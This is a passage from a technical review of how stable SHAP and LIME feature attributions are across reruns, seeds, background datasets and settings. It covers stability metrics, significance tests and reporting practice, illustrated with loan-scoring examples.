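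The best linear fit to a curved function depends on where the samples lie. By moving samples to more informative places, Green LIME can change the fit being estimated as well as the error in the estimate. A difference between its explanation and standard LIME's therefore isn't necessarily sampling noise.

### When exact computation is possible

Kernel SHAP is exact for a given background dataset if it evaluates every coalition, which the default budget allows with 11 or fewer features. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, points out that the values then have no sampling uncertainty. If a program never repeats a coalition, its error falls faster than $1/\sqrt{m}$ as it gets close to evaluating them all. An ordinary bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results, doesn't account for this, so Aanes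 proposes two versions that do.

For larger tables, computing exact values requires knowing the model's structure. Besides TreeExplainer for decision trees, Fumagalli and colleagues list exact methods for linear models, nearest-neighbour models, Gaussian processes and graph neural networks. A lender that uses a boosted tree model therefore has no good reason to accept coalition sampling error.

But Shapley values are exact only for a given value function. Musco and Witter state that their analysis begins once the value function is fixed, whichever baseline the user has chosen. The two explanations of the linear risk score were both exact, though one ranked credit use first and the other ranked debt first. Three of the four datasets that Hwang and colleagues used have ten or fewer features, so the Kernel SHAP runs on those three covered every coalition. Those runs still disagreed because each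 drew a new set of 100 background records.

### What a fixed seed achieves

A fixed seed produces the same random draws on every run. In the swap example, about a quarter of seeds put the two features in the wrong order. An analyst who fixes one of those seeds will get the wrong order on every rerun and may mistake the agreement between runs for evidence that the explanation is reliable.

Fixing the seed is still useful because it lets an auditor reproduce a lender's explanation and lets a programmer tell whether a code change altered the result. Using the same seed also helps when comparing two settings, since both explanations then use the same draws and part of the noise cancels. However, a fixed seed may not make a run repeatable. Hwang and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP's seed parameter does not control all of the randomness when the method samples coalitions.

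In the swap example, ten seeds have about a 94% chance of producing both orders at least once, so someone who prefers one order can almost always get it by choosing the seed. Baniecki and colleagues warn of such "random seed/state hacking" in research.

Splitting the computing budget among several seeds is more informative than using only one. Ten runs with a tenth of the samples each take about as much computation as one long run, and their average is usually about as accurate. The spread of the ten results also gives a standard error for every attribution, which a single run with a fixed seed cannot provide.

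## How the stability of an explanation is measured and reported

Repeated runs produce several lists of attributions, and how much they seem to disagree depends heavily on the measure. Suppose two runs of one method explain the same refused loan application:

| Feature | Run A | Rank in A | Run B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Credit use | 0.07 | 2 | 0.05 | 4 |
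| Income | 0.06 | 3 | 0.04 | 5 |
| Loan size | 0.05 | 4 | 0.07 | 2 |
| Account age | 0.04 | 5 | 0.06 | 3 |

No attribution moves by more than 0.02, but an applicant who receives the top three reasons would find two of them replaced.

### Distances and rank measures

The Euclidean distance between two attributions $\phi$ and $\phi'$ is

$$\sqrt{\sum_i (\phi_i - \phi'_i)^2} = \sqrt{4 \times 0.02^2} = 0.04$$

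which looks small beside attributions that sum to 0.40. This measure responds to a change of sign, whereas the rank measures below usually order features by absolute value and so can miss one.

Spearman correlation compares the two rankings. With $d$ features and a difference of $\delta_i$ between the two ranks of feature $i$,

$$r_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{d(d^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 16}{120} = 0.2$$

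where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. A swap at the bottom of the list counts as much as a swap at the top.

The top-$k$ Jaccard distance depends only on which features are in each top-$k$ set, not on their order. It is 1 minus the ratio of the number of features in both sets to the number in at least one. Here the top-3 sets share one of their five distinct features, so the distance is 0.8. For $k = 3$ the only possible values are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

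Rank-biased overlap (RBO) is a compromise that covers the whole list but gives more weight to the top. Let $A_\ell$ be the share of features that the two top-$\ell$ sets have in common. In the version that Hwang and colleagues use,

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d} p^{\ell-1}A_\ell + p^d, \qquad p = 1 - \frac{1}{d}$$

In the example, the shares are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 3/4 and 1, and $p$ is 0.8, so RBO is 0.81 and the distance, $1 - \mathrm{RBO}$, is 0.19.

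Kendall's W handles any number of runs at once. If $R_i$ is the sum of feature $i$'s ranks over $m$ runs and $\bar R$ is the average of these sums,

$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}{m^2(d^3-d)}$$

The rank sums here are 2, 6, 8, 6 and 8, so $W = 0.6$. For two runs, $W = (1 + r_S)/2$, so this is the same weak correlation on a different scale, even though 0.6 sounds like fair agreement.

$W$ can also be high when single features change rank a lot. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) ranked features by their overall importance in 100 credit-default models and found a $W$ of 0.9775, yet one repayment feature took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. The study compared different models, but $W$ would be calculated the same way for reruns on one model.

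### Two indices for LIME

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed two indices computed from repeated LIME calls. One, the Variables Stability Index (VSI), is the number of features two calls share divided by the number each call selects, averaged over all pairs of calls. If each call selects three features and every pair shares exactly one, the VSI is 1/3, or 33 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100.

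The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) uses a 95% confidence interval around each coefficient. It is the share of pairs of calls whose intervals for a feature overlap, averaged over the features. A feature that only one call selects has no pair to compare, so the average has to leave it out. In the example, only the late payments feature appears in both top-3 lists. Its coefficient is 0.18 both times, so the CSI is 100 while the VSI is 33. Visani and colleagues keep the two indices separate because they can differ in this way.

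They tried the indices on loan data from Italian financial institutions, using a boosted tree model, ten LIME calls and seven reported features. One choice of kernel width and ridge penalty gave high scores on both indices, while a bad choice gave a different explanation on each call. Computing the indices took about ten seconds on a laptop.

The CSI is a lenient test. Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when their coefficients are more than 3.92 standard errors apart, which sampling noise alone causes in about 0.6% of pairs. A smaller sampling budget hardly changes that rate, because the width of the intervals and the spread of the coefficients grow at the same rate. If the standard errors are right, the CSI should be about 99 at almost any sampling budget.

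A low CSI therefore mostly indicates that the standard errors are too small, which can easily happen with a narrow kernel. The paper's formula accounts for the number of perturbed samples but not for the information lost when a few samples carry most of the weight. For 16 features without bins and a kernel width of 1, the intervals are too narrow by a factor of about 2.6 if the surrogate model's errors are about equally large everywhere, and the CSI would be about 70. This effect probably contributes to the steady rise in CSI with kernel width that *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) reports on a toy dataset.

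### Judging whether a score is large

Fixed cut-offs for Kendall's $W$ are common but hard to defend, because the meaning of $W$ depends on the number of rankings. Random rankings have an average $W$ of $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of rankings, so two random rankings average 0.5. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) treats a $W$ above 0.7 as suitable for regulatory documents and one below 0.5 as low. It uses 30 subsamples, for which random rankings would average 0.03 and a $W$ of 0.5 corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of 0.48. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) equates a $W$ of 0 with random rankings, which is roughly true only when there are many rankings.

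A better approach is to compute how much agreement chance alone would produce. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) does this for $W$ by drawing a million sets of random rankings with the same numbers of raters and items. For two rankings of five features, 39% of random pairs agree at least as well as runs A and B.

Beating random lists is a low bar, though, since two runs on the same model and input ought to have a lot in common. Hwang and colleagues therefore use random models in which the two explanations share a structure. For Euclidean distance, they draw two sets of nonnegative attributions from a Dirichlet distribution, which splits a fixed total $T$ at random among the features. A leading group of $g$ features gets a share $a$ of the total on average, and a larger concentration $\kappa$ makes the draws more alike. The root-mean-square distance between two draws is

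$$\sqrt{\frac{2T^2}{\kappa+1}\left(1 - \frac{a^2}{g} - \frac{(1-a)^2}{d-g}\right)}$$

They set $T$ to 0.4 and $g$ to a third of the number of features, rounded down. They then vary $a$ from 0.6 to 0.8 and $\kappa$ from 5 to 15.

For rankings they use a Mallows model, which starts from a central order and makes a ranking less likely the more pairs of features it reverses. Each reversed pair multiplies the probability by $q$, so a $q$ of 0 would allow only the central order and a $q$ of 1 would make all orders equally likely. They draw both rankings around the same centre, with $q$ at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. For each measure, the lowest reference value becomes the threshold. With five features the comparison looks like this:

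| Measure | Runs A and B | Range of the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.04 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| Top-3 Jaccard distance | 0.80 | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| 1 − RBO | 0.19 | 0.17 to 0.25 |

The same pair is far below the reference on one measure and far above it on another. Whether its RBO of 0.19 exceeds the reference depends on $q$, because the reference is 0.17 at $q = 0.3$ and 0.22 at $q = 0.4$. Hwang and colleagues say that the ranges are not confidence intervals and that exceeding a threshold is not a significance test.

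The parameters can also make a test too easy or too hard to pass. The total $T$ is the same for every applicant, so an applicant with small attributions can hardly fail the Euclidean test. Two lists of five nonnegative attributions that each sum to 0.05, for example, can be at most 0.07 apart, which is below the threshold of 0.08. The top-3 threshold has the opposite problem. Replacing one feature is the smallest possible change, and its distance of 0.5 already exceeds the threshold, so the reference model adds nothing to a count of how often the set changes. A tail probability would be more informative. Two features are replaced, as here, in 3%, 7% and 12% of pairs at the three values of $q$.

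Hwang and colleagues chose the central values, such as a $q$ of 0.4, because these roughly match the variation in their own experiments. Their reference values can therefore show that an explanation is unusually unstable for SHAP, but not whether typical SHAP explanations are stable enough to use.

### Attribution separability

Instead of comparing pairs of runs, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, compare pairs of features. They run the method many times and estimate a smooth distribution for each feature's attribution. The distance between the distributions $p_i$ and $p_j$ of two features is

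$$D(p_i, p_j) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p_i, p_j)}{\int \max(p_i, p_j)}$$

which is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if $k$ is the largest number for which every pair among the top $k$ features is at least a threshold apart, usually 0.9. Someone with a 3-stable explanation can trust the order of the first three features but not necessarily the fourth.

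For normal distributions with equal standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\Delta$ apart, the paper derives

$$D = \frac{2\Phi(z) - 1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

The threshold of 0.9 then requires a gap of 2.67 standard deviations. This is fairly strict, because two features with that gap swap places in about 3% of runs if their errors are independent. Two features 0.02 apart with errors of 0.02, as in the earlier swap example, have a separability of 0.55 and would need about seven times the budget to reach the threshold.

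Conti and colleagues ran each method 50 times on each of 50 records from four datasets. For LIME and SHAP, the results changed little with fewer runs, although using only five overstated the separation on one dataset. On two datasets, SHAP's attributions were practically identical in every run, which gave it the maximum score. Such a score measures only the variation caused by what the runs randomise, so if they all use the same background dataset, it doesn't reflect how the attributions would change with a different one.

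The measure also doesn't account for how attributions move together. If a new background dataset raises two features' attributions by the same amount, their distributions can overlap heavily even though their order never changes. Counting how often one feature outranks the other avoids this problem and needs no smoothing.

A variant tests only whether the top $k$ features as a group are separable from the rest. On a dataset about customers who leave a company, LIME's top six features passed this test for about 60% of records, and its top four for about 30%. This variant is more relevant to a lender that must list several reasons in no particular order.

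### What stability cannot show

A program that returned "income, debt, loan size" for every applicant would be perfectly stable on every measure above, even though its explanations would be wrong for most applicants. Conti and colleagues note that a method with no relation to the model can reach the maximum k-stability. Visani and colleagues say that LIME's explanations can agree with one another without closely approximating the model.

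Choosing settings to maximise stability can make an explanation worse. In the *OptiLIME* experiment, wider kernels raised the CSI but made the surrogate model fit the original model less well. *OptiLIME* therefore lets the user set a minimum fit, then looks for the widest kernel that achieves it.

Instability doesn't prove that a method is wrong, since even an accurate method will keep swapping the ranks of two features that are nearly equal in importance. A report should list such features as tied.

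### BayesLIME's credible intervals

Users can also measure uncertainty from a single run. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which treat the surrogate regression as a Bayesian model. Both methods assume that the original model's output on a perturbed sample equals the surrogate's prediction plus a normal error with variance $\sigma^2/\pi_x(z)$, so samples with a low weight $\pi_x(z)$ may have larger errors. Combining this with a weak prior gives a probability distribution for each coefficient, whose mean is LIME's usual coefficient and whose middle 95% is a credible interval.

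The intervals also give a way to set the budget. After $S$ initial samples, the number still needed is

$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/z_\alpha)^2} - S$$

where $s^2$ is the weighted squared error per sample, $\bar\pi$ is the average weight, $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval and $W$ is the desired precision (not Kendall's W). In this formula $W$ works out as the distance from the middle of the interval to either end. If the surrogate's typical error is 0.3, an interval of ±0.02 takes about 3,460 samples in total.

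Slack and colleagues checked how often the 95% intervals from 100 samples contained the value from 10,000 samples. BayesLIME's intervals did so 96.9% of the time on German Credit and 95.5% on COMPAS, a dataset about rearrests. BayesSHAP's intervals were somewhat too narrow, at 89.6% and 87.9%. BayesLIME uses nearly the same variance formula as the CSI, so its intervals should also become too narrow when the kernel is narrow.

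The test uses the same method's answer with more samples as the true value. The intervals describe the error $e$ at the chosen settings and leave out any change in the target. In the earlier loan example, the coefficient was +5.7 points at a kernel width of 0.5 and −1.1 at a width of 3. With enough samples, BayesLIME would put a tight interval around either number, and neither interval would contain the other number. EAGLE, a newer method from *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026), produces narrower intervals than BayesLIME by choosing its samples more carefully, but its intervals don't measure the effect of the settings either.

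### What a report should contain

The effects of seeds and settings need to be treated separately. An online catalogue from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists sensitivity to a method's settings as a separate metric. To separate the two effects, a user can run several seeds at each setting. The spread within a setting estimates the sampling error, and the difference between the averages estimates how much the quantity being estimated changes with the setting. With $R$ runs at each of two settings and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ across runs, this difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)/R}$. Pooling all the runs into one interval would mix sampling error, which more computation can reduce, with the effect of the choice of setting, which someone has to justify.

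Hwang and colleagues give a five-run report for Alice, the loan applicant whose two top-3 lists had nothing in common:

| Feature | Median attribution | Range | Ranks | Runs in the top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
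| Duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

A feature belongs to the stable core if it ranks in the top 3 in at least four of the five runs. Alice has no stable core features, while the typical applicant in the same data has three. Five runs are enough to reveal instability as severe as Alice's, but too few to confirm that a feature is stable. A feature that ranks in the top 3 in 60% of all possible runs would still enter the core about a third of the time. If the core instead requires 16 of 20 runs, that chance falls to 5%.

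Alice's table covers only variation between runs. A complete report also has to say what the explanation compares the applicant with, and whether another reasonable comparison would change it. Here is an invented one for the applicant in runs A and B:

| Item | Entry and reason |
|---|---|
| Output explained | Predicted probability of default, 0.62, because the lender's cut-off applies to this number |
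| Method and software | Kernel SHAP, SHAP version 0.52.0 |
| Rule for absent features | Interventional, because the question is how the model uses its inputs |
| Main reference group | All training applicants, to explain why the risk is above average |
| Alternative reference group | Approved applicants, to explain what separates this person from people who got a loan |
| Background dataset | 100 records drawn at random from the group in each run, to limit computing time |
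| Budget | All 32 coalitions, so 3,200 model runs per explanation and no coalition sampling error |
| Defaults left unchanged | Cap of ten features, which has no effect on a model with five |
| Runs | 20 per reference group, with seeds 1 to 20 |

The results then go in separate columns for each reference group, as averages with the standard deviation across runs:

| Feature | All applicants | Runs in top 3 | Approved applicants | Runs in top 3 |
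|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.180 ± 0.012 | 20 of 20 | 0.200 ± 0.009 | 20 of 20 |
| Credit use | 0.063 ± 0.012 | 15 of 20 | 0.100 ± 0.009 | 20 of 20 |
| Loan size | 0.058 ± 0.012 | 12 of 20 | 0.030 ± 0.009 | 0 of 20 |
| Income | 0.052 ± 0.012 | 8 of 20 | 0.080 ± 0.009 | 20 of 20 |
| Account age | 0.047 ± 0.012 | 5 of 20 | 0.020 ± 0.009 | 0 of 20 |

Late payments rank first under both comparisons. The order of the other four features is still uncertain when the applicant is compared with all applicants, and the lender could settle it with a larger background dataset. The contribution of credit use differs by 0.037 between the two comparison groups, with a standard error of about 0.003, so using more records would not remove this difference.

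### Showing the uncertainty to readers

A full report suits an auditor, but it is less clear that applicants or caseworkers would benefit from seeing the uncertainty. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) tested this with lay people who rated wines using a model's score and attributions. Among the 131 participants in the analysis, showing the uncertainty of each attribution made decisions about 20% slower (18.3 seconds instead of 15.3). It did not significantly improve the decisions, trust in the model or the perceived helpfulness of the explanations.

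In interviews, some participants said that the uncertainty helped them understand the score. One used it to support her existing belief that a feature should have counted in the wine's favour, by adding that feature's whole margin of error to the score. The study is limited as evidence about loan explanations because the uncertainty came from noisy measurements of the wine, not from seeds or settings. The model's scores were also good in every case, so participants had no bad advice to detect.

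Slack and colleagues also ran a user study, but its 31 participants never saw an interval. They tried to recognise handwritten digits after the program had hidden the parts that LIME or BayesLIME ranked highest, and made more errors with BayesLIME's choices (30.7% against 25.7%). In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a study from a related field, experts disliked how a prototype presented the uncertainty of its forecasts, and only five of their 44 comments on it were positive. None of these studies showed readers how an explanation changes with the seed or the baseline, and Hwang and colleagues list communicating such variation to non-experts as future work.

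## Experiments that rerun the same explanation

Running a method several times on the same model and input measures only the errors that change from run to run, so it cannot detect bias, the error that is the same every time. This hardly matters for ordinary Kernel SHAP with a fixed background dataset, whose bias Covert and Lee found to be negligible. It matters much more for methods that give identical results on every run by removing the random draws.

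### A new background dataset for each run

Hwang and colleagues used four datasets and trained five types of model: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost, a simple neural network and the FT-Transformer, a transformer network for tables. They then explained every record in a held-out test set five times with the same trained model, using a different background dataset of 100 rows each time. The five runs give ten pairs to compare per record. In a separate set of runs, they retrained the model with different seeds and kept the explainer's seed fixed.

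The table gives their results for the FT-Transformer, using Kernel SHAP with randomly drawn background rows. They report the top-3 figures as the share of pairs above their reference threshold, which here is the share whose top-3 sets differ.

| Dataset | Features | Records explained | Coalitions evaluated | Pairs with different top-3 sets | Pairs with different leading features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
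| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | All 256 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 9,192 | All 256 | 24% | Not reported |
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 1,024 of 65,536 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | All 1,024 | 49% | 42.9% |

On Give Me Some Credit, where the model predicts serious late payment within two years, two runs gave different top-3 sets about half the time. The top-2 sets differed in 52.6% of pairs, so the differences were not limited to features moving in and out of third place. For 67.7% of applicants, the five runs did not all rank the same feature first. A lender that reported only the top feature from one run would miss the feature with the largest average attribution about 30% of the time.

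The share of pairs whose Euclidean distance exceeded the reference threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. On Give Me Some Credit, this was almost inevitable because the threshold is about 0.125 and most attributions are small. Only 6.7% of borrowers in the data fell seriously behind on payments, so if the model's average output is similar, the attributions for an applicant with a predicted risk of 3% add up to about −0.04.

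Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) with uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). The uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but on Give Me Some Credit the confident ones were less stable for several of the models. Small attributions may be the reason here too. Late payment is rare in this dataset, so a confident prediction is usually a prediction of repayment. Its output is close to the average, which leaves little to divide among ten features and probably makes the gaps between their attributions small.

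Alice, the rejected applicant in German Credit, had a predicted risk of 94%, and each of her five runs gave a different set of top-3 features. Her case is extreme, since only 0.2% of draws from the reference model of random rankings disagreed as much as her runs did, while 68% disagreed as much as the runs of the median applicant in the same data.

On the two small datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than drawing a new background did. On the two large ones, the new background changed them more. This makes sense because extra training data can make the model more stable, but the background dataset still has only 100 rows.

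### Larger and summarised backgrounds

A larger background dataset reduces the disagreement. Hwang and colleagues tried sizes from 25 to 1,600 records. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-3 sets fell from 49% with 100 records to 19% with 1,600. Sixteen times as many records should cut the sampling error to a quarter, but the disagreement fell by less than that, probably because many features have such similar attributions that even the smaller error can change their order. On Diabetes, the disagreement disappeared when the background was the whole training set of 313 records, because the program then used every record and every coalition instead of a random sample.

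Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, studied the same question in intensive care records from the MIMIC-III database. They trained a neural network to predict death in hospital from 21 variables, then drew 100 random background datasets at each of several sizes between 100 and 1,000 records. They explained the network's predictions with DeepExplainer, SHAP's program for neural networks, which does not sample coalitions. Going from 100 to 1,000 records cut the variance of the attributions, summed over all variables and patients, by a factor of about 13, compared with the factor of 10 expected from the square-root law.

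They also ranked the variables by their attributions summed over all 13,476 patients in the explanation set, so these rankings describe the model as a whole and not a single decision. To compare two rankings, they cut each into quarters and calculated two scores. The Jaccard score depends on which variables are in each quarter. The BLEU score, borrowed from machine translation, depends on whether the same variables appear next to each other in the same order in both rankings. With 100 background records, the Jaccard score averaged 0.868 and the BLEU score 0.432. With 1,000, they averaged 0.924 and 0.644. The scores differ so much because BLEU is very sensitive to small swaps. In a ranking of 12 variables, swapping two adjacent pairs can cut the BLEU score to 0.5 while the Jaccard score stays at 1.

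Yuan and colleagues found that the top and bottom quarters of the rankings were more stable than the middle two, and concluded that SHAP is more reliable for the most and least important variables. Part of this pattern in the Jaccard score comes from how they divided the rankings, because a variable can leave a middle quarter in either direction but can leave the top quarter only by moving down. The results from Give Me Some Credit also give reason not to trust which variable ranks first for a single applicant.

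A k-means summary makes repeated runs give the same explanation with much less computation, but in the earlier decision-tree comparison on Give Me Some Credit, that explanation differed from the one produced with the full training data. Results were similar for the other models that Hwang and colleagues trained on this dataset. Depending on the model, the top-3 sets from k-means centres and from the full training data differed in 78% to 90% of comparisons. The average Euclidean distance was 0.026 to 0.051, compared with 0.006 to 0.010 for plain random samples.

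The figures for the neural networks need some caution. For the FT-Transformer, the model outputs implied by the sampled and full-background explanations differed by up to 0.216, although both runs were supposed to explain the same predictions, so part of the distance between the explanations may not come from the background. The tree models did not have this problem, and their top-3 sets still differed in most comparisons. A user who checked k-means explanations only by rerunning them would see almost no variation and would not learn that the full training data usually gives different reasons.

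Explanations also varied between runs when absent features were handled with the conditional rule. On the Diabetes dataset, 83.9% of pairs of runs gave the same set of top-3 features with the conditional rule, compared with 77.0% with the interventional rule, averaged over two neural networks. The conditional estimator used all 313 training records and the interventional one only 100, so this difference does not show that conditioning itself helps.

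### Different coalitions with the same background

Hwang and colleagues could not fully control how Kernel SHAP samples coalitions, so they do not attribute all the variation between runs to the background. In their Kernel SHAP results, this caveat matters only on German Credit, the one dataset where the budget did not cover every coalition. Even with the full 790-record background, the top-3 sets for the neural networks on that dataset differed in roughly 9% to 13% of pairs, and this remaining variation must come from coalition sampling.

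In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) studied coalition sampling on its own. They group coalitions into layers. Layer 1 contains the coalitions with one feature present or one absent, layer 2 those with two present or two absent, and so on. Kernel SHAP first evaluates whole layers, then samples at random from all the remaining layers once the next one carries too little weight, even if the budget would cover that layer. Their method, ST-SHAP, fills layers in order as long as the budget allows and samples at random only from the first layer it cannot complete.

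With 15 features and a budget of 1,200 coalitions, the two procedures differ as follows:

| Layer | Coalitions in the layer | Kernel SHAP | ST-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | All 30 | All 30 |
| 2 | 210 | All 210 | All 210 |
| 3 | 910 | Part of a random 960 from layers 3 to 7 | All 910 |
| 4 | 2,730 | Part of the same 960 | Random 50 |
| 5 to 7 | 28,886 | Part of the same 960 | None |

Kelodjou and colleagues explained ten records from each of eight datasets, 20 times per record, and kept the top four features from every run. For one record from Dry Bean, a dataset about seed varieties, Kernel SHAP with 200 coalitions had a Jaccard score of 0.74. They define the score as the number of features selected in every run divided by the number selected in at least one run. With four features per run, that ratio must be either 1 or at most 0.6, so 0.74 is probably an average over pairs of runs.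 If so, and if no two runs differed by more than one feature, about 65% of pairs had different top-four sets.

ST-SHAP scored exactly 1 whenever the budget completed a layer. For the Boston housing data, which has 13 features, this happened at 26, 182 and 754 coalitions. Between those budgets it still varied, though it was generally more stable than Kernel SHAP. For a table of 16 features, such as the German Credit data above, the budgets are 32, 272 and 1,392 coalitions.

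Perfect agreement at 26 coalitions does not mean that 26 coalitions are enough. Kelodjou and colleagues proved that, with layer 1 alone, the attribution of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \tilde\phi_j + \frac{1}{d}\Big(v(D) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_i \tilde\phi_i\Big), \qquad \tilde\phi_j = \frac{v(\{j\}) - v(\emptyset) + v(D) - v(D \setminus \{j\})}{2}$$

Here $\tilde\phi_j$ is the average of what the feature adds on its own and what it adds when all the others are already present. The formula then splits whatever is left over equally among all the features, including any that the model ignores. Suppose a model has four inputs. It outputs 1 if an applicant has all three problems recorded by the first three inputs and 0 otherwise, and it ignores the fourth. For an applicant with all three problems and a baseline with none, each problem has a Shapley value of 1/3 and the unused input has 0. Layer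 1 gives 0.375 to each problem and −0.125 to the unused input on every run.

On real data, layer 1 usually preserved the ranking of the features better than the size of their values. Kelodjou and colleagues compared layer 1 with exact Shapley values on five datasets and three types of model. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was between 0.64 and 1. The average $R^2$, which measures how well the layer 1 values match the exact ones in size, was above 0.9 in several cases but 0.02 for a random forest on credit card defaults and −0.07 for another model on Dry Bean. They also found that ST-SHAP's fitted regression matched the model's outputs about as well as Kernel SHAP's, but they measured this on the coalitions used to fit the regression, which favours small budgets with similar coalitions.

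Coalition sampling causes the most instability in tables with many features. Hwang and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP on a heart arrhythmia dataset with 278 features and capped each explanation at ten features. Layer 1 has 556 coalitions, so a budget of 1,024 leaves 468 for the remaining layers, and layer 2 alone has about 77,000. The top-3 sets differed in 78% to 84% of pairs of runs, and two runs typically shared about five of their ten features. Each run also drew a new background, so the experiment does not separate the effect of coalition sampling from that of the background.

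SamplingSHAP averages each feature's contributions over random coalitions instead of fitting one regression as Kernel SHAP does. *An in-depth analysis of KernelSHAP and SamplingSHAP* (2025) compares the two methods' robustness, error and running time as the number of samples changes. It also tests changes to how Kernel SHAP selects and weights its samples. Both methods need many samples to separate close attributions.

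### How many ranks a single run can establish

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, turn this difficulty into a test. Given one explanation and the standard error of each attribution, their procedure starts at the top of the ranking and checks whether the leading feature really does have a larger target than all the others. If so, it moves on to the next rank, and it stops at the first one it cannot confirm. When the runner-up is the only serious rival, the test at the 5% level amounts to requiring

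$$\frac{\hat\phi_1 - \hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}} > 1.96$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard errors. In the earlier example, with a gap of 0.02 and errors of 0.02, the ratio is 0.71, so confirming the order would take about 7.7 times the budget.

They ran Kernel SHAP and SamplingSHAP 50 times on 30 records from each of five datasets, with neural networks as the models. The test rarely confirmed a wrong ranking, and the error rate stayed within the chosen limit in every setting. But it often confirmed little. On a 20-feature version of German Credit, it could not confirm even the leading feature for over a quarter of the records at the 5% level. The median record had one confirmed rank, and the highest count was six.

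Goldwasser and Hooker also let the program keep sampling until it can confirm the ranks the user wants. One version, StableSHAP, takes more samples for features that are hard to separate. On a record from the Adult income dataset, marital status led by such a wide margin that the first 100 samples were enough to settle its rank. On four of the five datasets, a version for Kernel SHAP never confirmed the exact order of the top five features within its sampling budget, although it could confirm which five they were for some records.

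### Repeated runs of LIME

LIME shows the same pattern, in which a few features recur in every run and the rest vary. Zhou and colleagues ran it 100 times on one breast cancer case, with 1,000 perturbed samples and five selected features per run. Only three features appeared every time, and their order changed between runs.

In *DLIME*, Zafar and Khan (2019) ran LIME ten times with 5,000 perturbed samples on one randomly chosen patient for each of six combinations of dataset and model. The table shows the average Jaccard distance between the selected features, as a percentage.

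| Dataset | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9% | 58% |
| Liver disease | 18% | 55% |
| Hepatitis | 16% | 39% |

The neural networks look far less stable, but each figure comes from a single patient, so another patient could give a quite different result. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that running the model takes up most of LIME's time, so users who want faster explanations tend to use fewer samples, which makes repeated explanations agree less.

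By comparison, LIME looks surprisingly consistent on images. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 photographs to explain an image classifier's top prediction. They divided each photograph into patches once and used the same patches for all ten runs. Kendall's $W$ averaged 0.889, with a standard deviation of 0.080 across photographs. With ten runs, this corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.88 between two runs. A patch typically moved about 1.4 places between them in the ranking of ten patches.

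That ranking covers only the ten patches with the largest average weights over all the runs. The score could therefore be affected only indirectly when a patch entered the top ten in some runs but not others, a change that the Jaccard distance counts. Two variants that fill hidden patches with realistic content had lower scores, 0.852 and 0.723. Lindl and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the filling depends on which other patches are hidden, so hiding a given patch no longer has a fixed effect on the image.

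### DLIME's removal of random sampling

Zafar and Khan ran those LIME experiments to test a replacement, DLIME, which generates no perturbed samples and uses real training records instead. It works in three steps:

1. The program groups the training records by repeatedly merging the most similar ones, and cuts the resulting tree where the gap between successive merges is largest. This produced two clusters for each of the datasets.
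2. It finds the training record nearest to the patient and picks that record's cluster.
3. It fits a linear regression to the model's predictions for the records in the cluster and reports the coefficients.

None of these steps involves a random draw, so the Jaccard distance between runs was zero in all six tests. Zafar and Khan did not test whether DLIME's explanations match the model better or worse than LIME's, although they note that the two can differ.

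DLIME's drawback is that it has less data to work with. The hepatitis dataset had 80 complete records, 64 of them for training, so the smaller of the two clusters held at most 32 records for a regression on about 20 features. LIME would have had 5,000 samples. Zafar and Khan acknowledge that a small dataset can produce poor clusters and less accurate explanations. Visani and colleagues add that DLIME may approximate the model badly in regions with few training records, which is where an unusual patient would be. With only two clusters, the explanation also draws on a large part of the training data, so it is not very local.

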